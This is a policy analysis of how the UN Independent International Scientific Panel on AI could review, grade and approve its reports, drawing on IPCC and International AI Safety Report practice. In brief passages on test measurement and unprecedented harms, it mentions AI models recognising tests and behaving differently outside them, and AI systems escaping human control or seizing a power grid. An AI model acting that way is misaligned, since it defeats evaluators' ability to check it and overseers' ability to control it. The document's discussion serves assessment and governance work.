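An outside reader would probably have found some of the mistakes. The members write in the executive summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the body of the report the figure is roughly 60% since 1940, and only for the United States. Several works, including the 2026 International AI Safety Report, appear twice in the list of 386 references. Two entries on health care in African languages have different titles and authors but the same web address, so at least one is wrong.

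None of these slips changes a main finding, but they suggest that nobody had time to check every reference. The glacier date got into the IPCC's report through an unchecked reference.

### How the International AI Safety Report gets outside review in a year

The International AI Safety Report has a timetable much closer to the one the Panel needs. Its planning phase ran from February to July 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the report came out in February 2026, which left about seven months for most of the writing and review. More than 100 experts contributed, but only about 30 wrote the text, under a chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads.

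Outside specialists read early drafts on their subjects. The writers then combined the chapters and sent the whole draft to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and a group representing companies and civil society. The last group included 18 companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 30 civil society organisations. Dozens of other people commented informally.

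This is much quicker than the IPCC's process because far fewer people write the report, the full text goes through one main review and no government has to approve it. The 2026 edition also left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. The Panel cannot save time this way, because its mandate covers all of those subjects.

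The process has weaknesses that the Panel should not copy. The writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate", and Bengio and colleagues mention no equivalent of the IPCC's Review Editors. At least five of the reviewing organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, also employed members of the writing team. Companies reviewed a report about the risks of their own products. They can correct technical errors that few others would notice, but they have an interest in softer wording. The IPCC publishes review comments with the authors' replies, and doing the same here would let readers see what changes the companies asked for and whether they were made.

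### A calendar for the 2027 report

The first Global Dialogue ended on 7 July 2026, and the next takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, directly before a United Nations forum on science and technology. The Panel's first annual cycle therefore lasts about ten months.

Governments need time to read the report before the Dialogue. The UN usually aims to issue meeting documents in all six official languages six weeks before a meeting, which in this case would be 22 March. In 2026 governments had five days. On its page for the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the executive summary in all six languages but the full text only in English and French, so a diplomat who works in Arabic or Spanish could read the findings but not the evidence for them.

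Allowing six weeks for editing and translation, the members would have to agree the final text by 8 February. The remaining steps fill the time back to the week after the Geneva meeting:

| Dates | Weeks | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July – 23 August 2026 | 6 | Scoping; choosing section authors and Review Editors |
| 24 August – 15 November | 12 | Drafting, with outside specialists reading each section as it is ready |
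| 16 November – 13 December | 4 | Outside review of the whole draft |
| 14 December – 24 January 2027 | 6 | Revision, with written replies to the main comments |
| 25 January – 7 February | 2 | Second check of changed passages; members agree the text |
| 8 February – 21 March | 6 | Copy-editing, reference checks and translation |
| 22 March – 2 May | 6 | Governments read the published report |
| 3 – 4 May | | Global Dialogue |

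The ordinary evidence cut-off would be 16 November, when the whole draft goes to reviewers. The members could add a few exceptional results until 25 January, as long as someone outside the Panel checked the new passages. Without these late additions, the newest evidence would be 18 weeks old at publication. Working Group I's cut-off was 27 weeks before publication, so the evidence would be only about nine weeks fresher, even though the whole process would be several times faster. The Dialogue would follow six weeks after publication. At the rate of progress the Panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete could roughly double between the cut-off and the Dialogue.

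Six weeks is a short time for revision, but the number of comments should be manageable. Working Group I received about 33 comments for every page of its final report. At that rate, a 100-page report would attract about 3,300, or roughly 80 per Panel member. People may argue more about AI than about atmospheric physics, so the number could be higher. Even then, sorting comments as the InterAcademy Council proposed would limit the written replies to a few dozen serious issues.

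On this calendar, outside reviewers would have a complete draft in early December 2026. The members could finish the draft as late as 18 January, allow three weeks for review and four for revision, and still publish in six languages on 19 April. Governments would then have two weeks to read it. If the draft were any later, the Panel would have to cut the review or the translations, or present a report that governments had had little time to read.

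### What a shorter review loses

A short open review would disadvantage countries with few specialists the most. When the IPCC gave governments nearly 14 weeks to comment, three quarters of its members still did not. A ministry with one AI adviser is unlikely to organise a response in four weeks, whereas a large AI company can assign a team the same day. The Panel could therefore receive few comments from countries that have no assessment of their own and more from the firms it assesses. It could reduce this imbalance by recruiting reviewers from each region in advance and telling them when the draft will arrive.

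Authors would also have less time to settle disagreements. Working Group I's authors held four main meetings over about three years, so an author who lost an argument at one meeting could bring new evidence to the next. In a seven-month process, it is easier to report both positions than to resolve the disagreement. That is acceptable when the evidence conflicts, but if the authors ran out of time, readers may mistake the two positions for a genuine scientific dispute.

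The calendar also replaces a full second review with a two-week check of passages that have changed. This check would catch a wrong number in a new sentence, but it could easily miss a new sentence that contradicts an old one in another section unless at least one reader rereads the whole report.

### Ways to make up for lost time

A standing team of authors saves time at the start of each report. The IPCC took four and a half months to invite nominations and choose its authors, and 63% of them had never worked on an IPCC report. The Panel's members serve three-year terms, so they can start the next report as soon as they have presented the last one. But they will be assessing evidence they have already interpreted in public, and may be slow to admit that last year's conclusion was wrong. New outside reviewers each year would help. A standing team also needs people to keep track of the literature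 between reports. In the IPCC's progress report, Working Group I warned that the growing volume of research could place an "unsustainable burden" on its Chapter Scientists, who do much of this work.

Parallel review probably saves the most time for the least loss. Specialists can read the section on health while other members are still writing about jobs, much as specialists did with early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Experts and governments can also review the full text at the same time, as they do with the IPCC's second draft. Translators could begin with the glossary, as the IPCC's did, so the terms are settled before the full text reaches them. But the four-week review of the whole draft has to stay, because people who see only one section cannot notice if the executive summary and the economy chapter give different figures for new jobs.

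Publishing the draft would let anyone look for mistakes, including researchers whom no government or Panel member would have thought to invite, without lengthening the schedule. The IPCC released the comments and replies for Working Group I's report only after the text was final, which spared the authors public arguments over sentences they might later delete. A public draft on AI would attract press coverage and lobbying, and chatbots make it easy to send thousands of comments. The Panel could limit these problems by asking commenters to give their names, affiliations and sources, and by letting Review Editors set aside duplicates.

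The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its September brief on the Hugging Face incident as an "advance unedited version" and announced the findings to the press on the same day. Once journalists have reported a finding, a later correction will reach fewer people than the finding did. A real consultation draft would give a closing date for comments and a date for the final version, and the Panel would not issue a press release until the final version was published.

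Corrections take the least effort of these measures, and the Panel needs a procedure for them however long its review lasts. Under the IPCC's protocol, anyone can report a possible error. Working Group I dealt with many possible errors reported before it printed its report in 2022, and planned to record later ones in a public spreadsheet. The Panel still needs corrections alongside the progressive updates it has promised, because adding new evidence is different from admitting that a statement was wrong when it was published. If the Panel does both by replacing a file without notice, readers will not know whether it has added evidence or corrected an error.

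The Panel could handle errors with a simple procedure. It would acknowledge each report of an error within two weeks, have someone other than the original author decide on it, publish the old and new wording side by side with the date, and then correct all six language versions. For serious errors, it should also write to every government's mission in New York, because an official who has already copied a wrong figure into a national strategy has no reason to check the Panel's website again.

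## Admissible evidence and statements of uncertainty

A corrections procedure deals with statements that were wrong when published. Readers also need to know how far to trust a statement that may be right but rests on one company's test, or on a paper whose results nobody has tried to replicate. The IPCC has rules on which sources its authors may use and a fixed vocabulary for how certain they are. The Panel would have to adapt some of the source rules to AI, but it could adopt the vocabulary almost unchanged.

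### Why journals are not enough

Much of the leading research on AI appears as preprints, which researchers post online before peer review or instead of it. Of the first 40 works in the United Nations report's reference list, 11 are preprints, seven are documents or web pages from AI companies, and only eight are journal articles or papers from the main proceedings of academic conferences. These 40 works support the opening pages, on capabilities, measurement and market concentration, and the mix may well differ for health or education. But a Panel that accepted only peer-reviewed work could have said little about current models.

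It would also have had to ignore facts that only developers can collect. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data suggesting that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Outsiders, including university researchers, cannot see the conversations, so they could not have produced this figure and cannot easily check how the company recognised a crisis.

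### The IPCC's rules for other sources

The IPCC has never relied on journals alone. It cited more than 66,000 sources in its sixth assessment cycle, and the IPCC (2024) notes that practical experience of cutting emissions or adapting to climate change may appear only outside the usual journals.

Under the IPCC (2018) procedures, authors give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies, research institutions and international organisations. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of results are not acceptable. The *New Scientist* article behind the Himalayan glacier date would fail this test. The WWF report that repeated the date could still pass, so the rule works only if authors check what a report is based on.

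The procedures require each chapter team to review the quality and validity of a source before using it. If the source is not publicly available, the authors send a copy to the IPCC's support staff, reviewers can ask to see it, and the Secretariat stores it after publication. Authors may cite papers that are still under journal review when the IPCC draft goes out for comment, but a journal must have accepted them by the cut-off date. In the sixth cycle, that date fell one to three months before the authors completed the final draft.

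Two of these rules work badly for AI. The rule on preprints is a problem because some never go to a journal, and others reach one only after the developer has replaced the model they describe. The ban on blogs is too broad, because METR and Anthropic both publish detailed technical results as web posts, and the Panel cites both. If the Panel applied the ban literally, it would reject a careful test published on a blog but could accept a much weaker company report in a more formal format.

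### A rule for AI sources

The Panel could instead judge a source by how much of its method and data it discloses. The table shows one way to do this while keeping the IPCC's requirement that report authors check everything they cite.

| Source | When authors could use it | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | The method is clear enough to check, and a specialist outside the author team has read it | A finding, with less confidence until other researchers repeat it |
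| Company report | The company gives the model version and test conditions, and authors label the report as industry evidence | What a model did in a test, or what the company observed among its users |
| Government test | The agency publishes its method and any limits on its access to the model | What a particular version could do under those conditions |
| Incident database | The entry leads to an original record that authors have read | That an event happened, but not how common such events are |
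| News article or social media post | Only as a lead to a better source | No scientific finding |

To mark industry evidence, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any paper that a for-profit AI company published, or for which more than half the authors work at such companies. The Panel could easily do the same. The asterisk would miss a paper with two company employees among five authors, so the Panel's writers would still have to check who did the work. If a main finding rested only on asterisked sources, the Panel should say so in the sentence that states the finding, because few ministers read the references.

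Confidential data are harder to review. The IPCC can give reviewers an unpublished report, but a developer is unlikely to let hundreds of reviewers read its internal test results. It might let one independent evaluator inspect them and publish an account of what it checked. Unless the developer allows at least that, the Panel should treat its statement about the results as a claim rather than as evidence.

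*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields, points out that records in incident databases often omit which tools or capabilities the AI system used. Public lists of software vulnerabilities, it adds, typically do not record AI's part in an attack. Reporting also varies between places. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, so a rise in European cases might reflect the new duty rather than more harm.

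Preprints can be revised at any time, so the Panel's staff would need to save the version each report author read and check for a newer one shortly before the report is published.

### What AI tests measure

A source that passes these checks may still show less than its headline suggests. The measurement problems the Panel lists affect most of the evidence on what AI can do and how safe it is.

The Panel contrasts companies' safety tests of their own models with the rigorous assessment of medicines and aircraft by independent bodies. A company can run a test honestly and still choose the questions its model handles best, so authors should always state who designed a test as well as who ran it.

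To stop models from memorising the answers, researchers increasingly keep test questions private. Outside experts then cannot judge the quality of the questions, so authors have to rely on the reputation of whoever holds them.

Tests can also become too easy quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, may soon have the same problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported a score of about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but by July the Panel was reporting a best score of 88%.

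Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently outside it. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than a worrying one, which shows that the model can do something dangerous.

The length of task that AI agents can complete depends on how reliably they must succeed. Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which leading systems in 2025 completed software tasks that take a person about two and a half hours, with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the limit was 20 to 30 minutes. A report that said only that AI "can complete" tasks of a certain length would hide this difference, which is at least fivefold.

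Good test scores do not guarantee good results in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

The Panel's suggested remedies also have limits. Realistic test environments cost more to build than question-and-answer tests, and independent evaluators would need deeper access to closed models to examine their internal activity. Monitoring after release is limited because developers have no common standard for sharing usage data while protecting privacy, and they can't see how people use models that anyone can download.

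### Confidence and likelihood

According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), Working Group I mostly used probabilities to express uncertainty in the fourth assessment, Working Group II combined them with statements of confidence, and Working Group III used a qualitative approach. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a common system, which the Panel could use across its seven domains.

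Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two judgements they choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. They have no formula for this step, but confidence rises with evidence and agreement. The confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

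When authors can estimate a probability, they use a second scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome described as "likely" could also be almost certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer a specific range, such as 90–95%, when authors know enough to give one. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

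The right scale depends on how much researchers know. When even the direction of an effect is unclear, authors should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning confidence, and explain what would lead to each result. For example, Bengio and colleagues cannot say whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. Authors can often assign confidence when a finding gives the direction of an effect but not its size, such as the Panel's finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons. They can use likelihood terms once they have a credible range or probability, but should give the probability of a particular event only if they have high or very high confidence in it.

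Whatever terms they choose, authors write a "traceable account" in the chapter that explains how they weighed the evidence. If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a fact.

### Grading the evidence on young workers

The Panel's two main employment results illustrate what this system would add. They are a 15% relative decline in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations and near-zero effects in Denmark. The Panel attributes the contrast to the two countries' different institutions.

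Bengio and colleagues cite research that makes this explanation less convincing. National studies in both countries found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that since late 2022 employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, but had held steady or grown among older workers in those occupations. UK firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly for junior jobs. The gap between the American and Danish results may therefore come partly from comparing young workers with a whole workforce, rather than from differences between the two countries.

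The word "relative" also needs explaining. If employment in a comparison group had grown by 5%, a relative decline of 15% would mean an actual fall of about 11%. The Panel does not name the comparison group or give a margin of error, so a reader cannot tell how many jobs are involved or how precise the estimate is.

Using the research that the two reports cite, an author might grade the main claims like this:

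| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies have not detected an effect of AI on total employment in the United States or Denmark | Medium | High | Medium confidence |
| Employment has declined among early-career workers in the most exposed US occupations | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
| AI caused most of that decline | Limited | Medium | Limited evidence, medium agreement |
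| Different institutions explain the different US and Danish results | Limited | Low | Limited evidence, low agreement |

Another author could reasonably move some of these grades up or down. The first claim gets only medium confidence because there are few national studies and small effects can disappear in national totals. On one online platform, for example, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, which would hardly show in national figures. The third claim is weaker than the second because a downturn in the same industries could also have hit beginners first.

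None of these grades supports a forecast. A finance minister could conclude that training for young office workers deserves attention now, but not that AI is "likely" to reduce total employment by 2030.

### Harms without precedent

Likelihood terms work well for heavy rainfall because meteorologists have long records and can test their models against them. Nobody has a record of pandemics that people created with AI, or of AI systems permanently escaping human control. Few experts could have high confidence in a probability for either, so under the IPCC's guidance authors should not normally assign one.

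The terms also fit catastrophes poorly. An author could correctly call a disaster with a 30% chance "unlikely", though few governments would accept such odds. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from one in a hundred down to zero, and the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million matters a great deal for an event that might kill millions. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may interpret the words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

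Authors can assess the likelihood of an event separately from its effects. They might have little idea how likely an AI agent is to gain control of a power grid, but high confidence that a long blackout would kill people. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend considering this approach for outcomes with severe consequences, and encourage authors to describe unlikely extremes as well as the middle of the range.

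Scenarios avoid the need for a single forecast. Bengio and colleagues include four from the OECD, in which AI progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but gives no probabilities. A government can test a policy against each one, but without probabilities a minister can also choose the most convenient. The Panel found in July that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating, which makes a stall less plausible than it was in February.

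Expert elicitation can provide rough probabilities. A facilitator asks specialists for estimates in a structured way, then combines the answers. Specialists in nuclear safety and terrorism have used the method, but it is slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues also found that few people know both AI and a field such as biology well enough. Professional forecasters might help, though their skill may not extend to such technical questions. Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of experts, and the models' estimates sometimes correlated closely with people's. The Panel should avoid this for its main findings, because it would be relying on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems.

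Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins. The Panel could start with its own forty members, who could do this in an afternoon. Publishing the spread of their answers would be more informative than publishing a sentence they had all negotiated.

Risk models break a harm into steps and estimate each one. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers attempt a five-step attack 100 times a year and have a 50% chance of completing each step. If the steps are independent, about three attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, about eight succeed, so a modest improvement at every step more than doubles the number of successful attacks.

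The assumption of independence is often wrong. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the first case above, if the same attackers tended to succeed at every step, up to 50 attempts could succeed instead of three. Modelling these connections takes far more data, because five variables have ten pairs and ten variables have 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence.

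They therefore favour several models built on different assumptions. If the results agree, readers can have more confidence in them, and if they differ, the assumptions behind the difference show where more research would help most. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all a government needs to choose between the safeguards. The paper's lead author and one of its co-authors helped develop the two methods it compares, so the Panel should also look for models from other teams. Agreement between models would be much weaker evidence if every team used the same tests and consulted the same experts.

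Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the disasters in these AI models have not happened, and using several models does not solve that problem. Modellers can vary their assumptions to find conclusions that change easily, but a conclusion that holds up may still be wrong. The models also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so many of their estimates are best read as minimums. They are adequate for comparing safeguards but not for declaring a system safe.

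### How the two AI reports express doubt and dissent

The Panel's preliminary report has no section defining terms for certainty, and its members mostly use ordinary words such as "may" and "evidence suggests". This sometimes makes the report inconsistent. In one chapter, the members treat the difference between American and Danish employment as evidence about institutions, but in another they write that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about labour-market effects. They would probably have noticed the mismatch if they had put a confidence level beside each statement.

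The Panel is clearer when it lists what it does not know. Its seven examples of evidence gaps are biological and chemical misuse by non-state groups, the environment, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, productivity, employment, and effects on individuals and societies. Productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work, and existing studies measure savings on current tasks better than the value of new products. Economies have created new work in the past, but new work may not be good or reach everyone. Researchers have evidence of harm and use at particular moments, but do not know how the effects on individuals and societies accumulate.

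Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. Developers could report energy and water use in a standard format within a few years if governments required it. The effects of growing up with AI companions will take far longer to study, and no ethical experiment could show how often AI would help someone start a pandemic. The comprehensive report could classify each gap accordingly, so that governments know whether to pay for research or plan without the evidence.

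Bengio and colleagues also rely largely on ordinary prose, but their sections on individual risks list evidence gaps next to the findings they limit. They explain well why experts disagree. For instance, they say that much of the dispute among economists about jobs comes from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. A reader can then decide which assumption seems more reasonable.

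Disagreement among the authors themselves is harder to find in either report. Bengio and colleagues say that contributors differ on some points and that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views. The Panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". These disclaimers protect the authors, but readers cannot tell whether one member objected to a minor example or ten objected to the warning about loss of control.

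The IPCC has stricter rules on recording disagreement. Its Lead Authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, and Review Editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant differences that remain. The Panel's members already describe their task as documenting disagreement as well as consensus. For each main finding, they could add a short note on how many members disagreed, why, and what evidence would change their minds. Members could stay anonymous if they feared pressure from a government or employer.

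## Choosing the experts and approving the text

A minister could judge how firm a finding is from a note on how many members disagreed, but would still not know who chose those members or whether a government had changed their wording. Because governments approve the IPCC's summaries, they find it hard to reject the findings later, but each government can also press for softer language. Governments cannot soften the Panel's text, but they have not agreed to stand by it either.

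### What approval is for

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke argues that an assessment can lose its scientific credibility if governments are too involved, and can become irrelevant to governments if it is completely isolated from them. Government approval makes the findings harder to ignore, because a delegate who has argued over a sentence and then accepted it cannot easily tell treaty negotiators later that it is wrong.

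Industry, which funds much of the research on AI, can also exert pressure. Government approval of the text does not reduce that pressure, so the choice of experts matters as much as control of the text. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) treat independence from industry and from states as separate problems, and argue that the Panel had not shown how it secured either.

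### Line-by-line approval in the IPCC and IPBES

The IPCC's authors draft a summary, and government delegates go through it line by line in a plenary session with the authors present. Any government can object to a sentence. The authors can resist changes that would contradict the underlying chapters, so delegates argue mostly about emphasis, examples and what to leave out. Small groups reword disputed passages and bring them back to the plenary until nobody objects. Governments also accept the full chapters, but they don't negotiate each line. Under the IPCC's principles, a government that still disagrees can have its view recorded, though delegates usually prefer to keep negotiating or drop the passage.

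Governments cut much of the summary of the IPCC's Working Group III when they met to approve it in Berlin in April 2014. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates refused any text that conflicted with their positions in the climate negotiations. They agreed on the section about international cooperation only after deleting almost 75% of it, including nearly all the explanations and examples. They also removed figures that grouped countries by income.

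This happened largely because governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a chart showing which groups of countries emitted most could have influenced who had to cut most. Researchers could still find the deleted material in the full report, but few ministers would look there.

Berlin was not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved versions and found that summaries generally grew by roughly a sixth to a half during government review and approval, but politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree shrank. In the one summary that the researchers followed through every stage, authors made most of the changes before the plenary session began, mainly to improve clarity and rigour.

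Length is a poor measure of a sentence's strength, because the added words may be qualifications. Two of the researchers, Mastrandrea and Field, had held senior posts in Working Group II, so they had some reason to think well of the process. Even so, their results suggest that approval does most harm where a finding affects a negotiation already under way. The UN is not negotiating an AI treaty, so approval would do this kind of harm to fewer findings about AI. The Panel's figures on how much of the world's computing power the United States and China hold might be an exception.

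Scientists can also weaken findings on their own, and removing governments from the process would not prevent that. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tended to underestimate future changes because their profession values restraint.

IPBES uses almost the same procedure. Its member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and accept the chapters without negotiating them. Its assessments take about three years, so line-by-line approval is possible on a shorter cycle than the IPCC's. That is still far too long for an annual report on AI. Oweke adds that approval in the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

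### The Oxford proposal for a voting council

In April 2025, while the UN was still negotiating the Panel's design, Morse and colleagues proposed a way to involve governments without giving each of them a veto. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms. The council would approve the list of experts and, each year, the experts' main report. It would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority.

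The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to amend a passage, which would take 27 votes if every member voted. A single state that disagreed with a finding could add a footnote saying so. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to the reservations that states can often enter about particular paragraphs when they join a treaty. They also point to the councils of states that oversee technical work in civil aviation and nuclear energy.

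The treaty comparison is imperfect, because a state can use a reservation to limit what it promises to do but cannot decide whether young workers have lost jobs. Still, a footnote has one clear advantage over the IPCC's method, because it shows readers which government objected and what the experts originally wrote. In an approved IPCC summary, the objection usually appears only as vaguer wording.

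The power to amend is much harder to defend. The proposal would let the council overrule the experts without any test of whether the new wording matches the evidence. The bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134 members. If the council had the same make-up as the UN, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, enough to rewrite any sentence. Its members disagree too much to vote together often, but they might on a finding about access to technology.

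Morse and colleagues would reserve three or four seats for each region and, by custom, always include the leading AI countries. Those countries still could not stop an amendment on their own. But the whole report would need 27 votes to pass, so any 14 states could block it. Gathering 14 states is harder than using one country's veto, but rival blocs could probably do it in a year when relations were bad.

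The UN would do better to let governments record objections in footnotes but not amend the text. The 153 governments without a council seat at any given time should have the same right to comment. Printing up to 193 sets of objections would make the report unreadable, so they would have to go in an online annex.

### From two committees to one panel

The UN's first draft, the zero draft of March 2025, would have kept governments further from the text. The draft, which the ICC reproduced beside its comments, divided the work between two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee all the reports. The General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, eight from each of the UN's five regions, to contribute to reports that the experts led. Governments would therefore have had more freedom in choosing the advisers than the experts, although the advisers had less power. Members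 of both committees would have served in a personal capacity, unlike the states on the Oxford council.

By June, the UN General Assembly draft had merged the committees into one panel of 40. Governments gained a vote on the authors, because the Assembly would appoint them, but the Secretary-General would propose all the names. In February 2026, Ukraine objected to one expert and abstained on the entire list.

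The merger also removed a useful safeguard. The zero draft allowed members to serve a second term and had the first group of experts leave after two years, so that experienced and new members would overlap. The final resolution has no staggered terms and does not mention reappointment. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, and unless the Assembly acts before then, the Panel could lose all its experienced members at once.

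The rule on conflicts of interest was weakened during the negotiations and then strengthened again. The March draft required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The June draft only encouraged disclosure, although it specified that conflicts could be "actual, potential and perceived". In August the UN General Assembly made disclosure compulsory again, at nomination and throughout a member's term. The final text omits the words "actual, potential and perceived", but it covers interests that "may affect impartiality", which probably includes potential conflicts.

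### How the UN chose the members

The resolution also required a published open call with stated criteria, and barred UN employees from serving. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. The June draft had neither the ban on UN employees nor the two-member limit.

According to the United Nations, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew applicants from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise against balance between disciplines, regions and sexes. He also had to give candidates nominated by governments "due consideration", which the resolution does not define. Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, so governments had eight days to examine them before the vote.

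The panel is unusually broad. Its 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. A panel chosen on publication records alone would presumably have included far more Americans. That might have raised its technical standing a little, but would have given other governments an easy reason to dismiss the report.

The limit on nationality is less effective at limiting national influence. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named two members who work for technology companies. Joëlle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Barral counts towards France's limit and Tadesse towards Ethiopia's, though both employers belong to American corporations.

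### Members who work for AI companies

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, and doubts whether the Panel can keep the independence from industry that governments wanted. Employees have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research. The limit on affiliation does little to protect the Panel's independence, because it allows up to two employees from each company and does not limit the total from the industry.

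There is a reasonable case for including some company staff. The ICC argued during the negotiations that many advances in AI come from private companies, so the Panel needed scientists who do that work. Someone who has trained a large model may spot an implausible published test result that a labour economist would miss. Excluding company staff would not end the industry's influence, because many university researchers depend on its grants and computers.

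Morse and colleagues proposed a way to use industry's knowledge without giving its employees control of the main report. Their rules would bar current employees of companies and governments from the expert committee, as well as consultants paid significant sums by either, but would allow former employees to join. Each of the four specialist working groups could include up to three people with industry ties, and a separate council of companies would comment on drafts. Under these rules, the four members Oweke counts could have advised on the evidence but not written the annual report.

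Since the UN chose to admit company employees, it has to manage their interests. According to the United Nations report, each member has formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise would cover a manager telling an employee what to write, but not an employee's sincere belief that the company's products were safe.

Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, described further safeguards to the General Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members update their disclosures continually and follow confidentiality arrangements. The Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents, and members raise concerns about undue influence with one another. The European Union had asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its deliberations, and the limits on access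 are at least a partial answer.

These rules help the members to watch one another, but outsiders have to take the results on trust. When the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues criticised it for including no declarations of individual members' interests. They describe three ways in which other international bodies handle them:

- The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations in a public, searchable database.
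- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal (when a member must withdraw from a discussion). Recusal matters more than publication. The Panel's first brief assessed a failure by OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake. A published form would show that a member works for Microsoft, but only a recusal rule would settle whether that member should help judge OpenAI. A sensible rule would let such members answer technical questions but have them leave before the others agreed the wording.

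Members' research interests, as well as their employment, can affect a report. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the preliminary report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research of some prominent members. They do not question those members' integrity. Scientists naturally think their own subject is important, and no financial disclosure form would reveal that. The remedy is to publish the reasons for choosing each subject, as a scoping paper would.

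In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Such an allegation is hard to rebut without public declarations of interest.

### How members settle disagreements

Oweke's other main criticism is that the resolution leaves the rules of procedure unsettled. Governments write these rules for the IPCC and IPBES, but the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work them out without government guidance and with a report due within months.

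By June the members had a working method, which Bengio explained to the General Assembly. They ranked the seven working groups, one for each domain of the report, by where they thought they could contribute most. Any member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. After the Madrid meeting, a smaller editorial group with at least one person from each working group met weekly to make urgent decisions, and any other member could join.

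In Madrid the members also asked what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They agreed that each member would have time to read the finished text and then decide whether to sign off on it. Anyone who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but no member could veto the majority's view. Bengio said nobody had used the procedure, because the members had managed to negotiate their differences.

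UN Transcripts also records Ressa saying that during drafting any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a passage, and that such dissent "stays visible". The other members may have been able to see it, but readers of the preliminary report see only its general statement of broad consensus.
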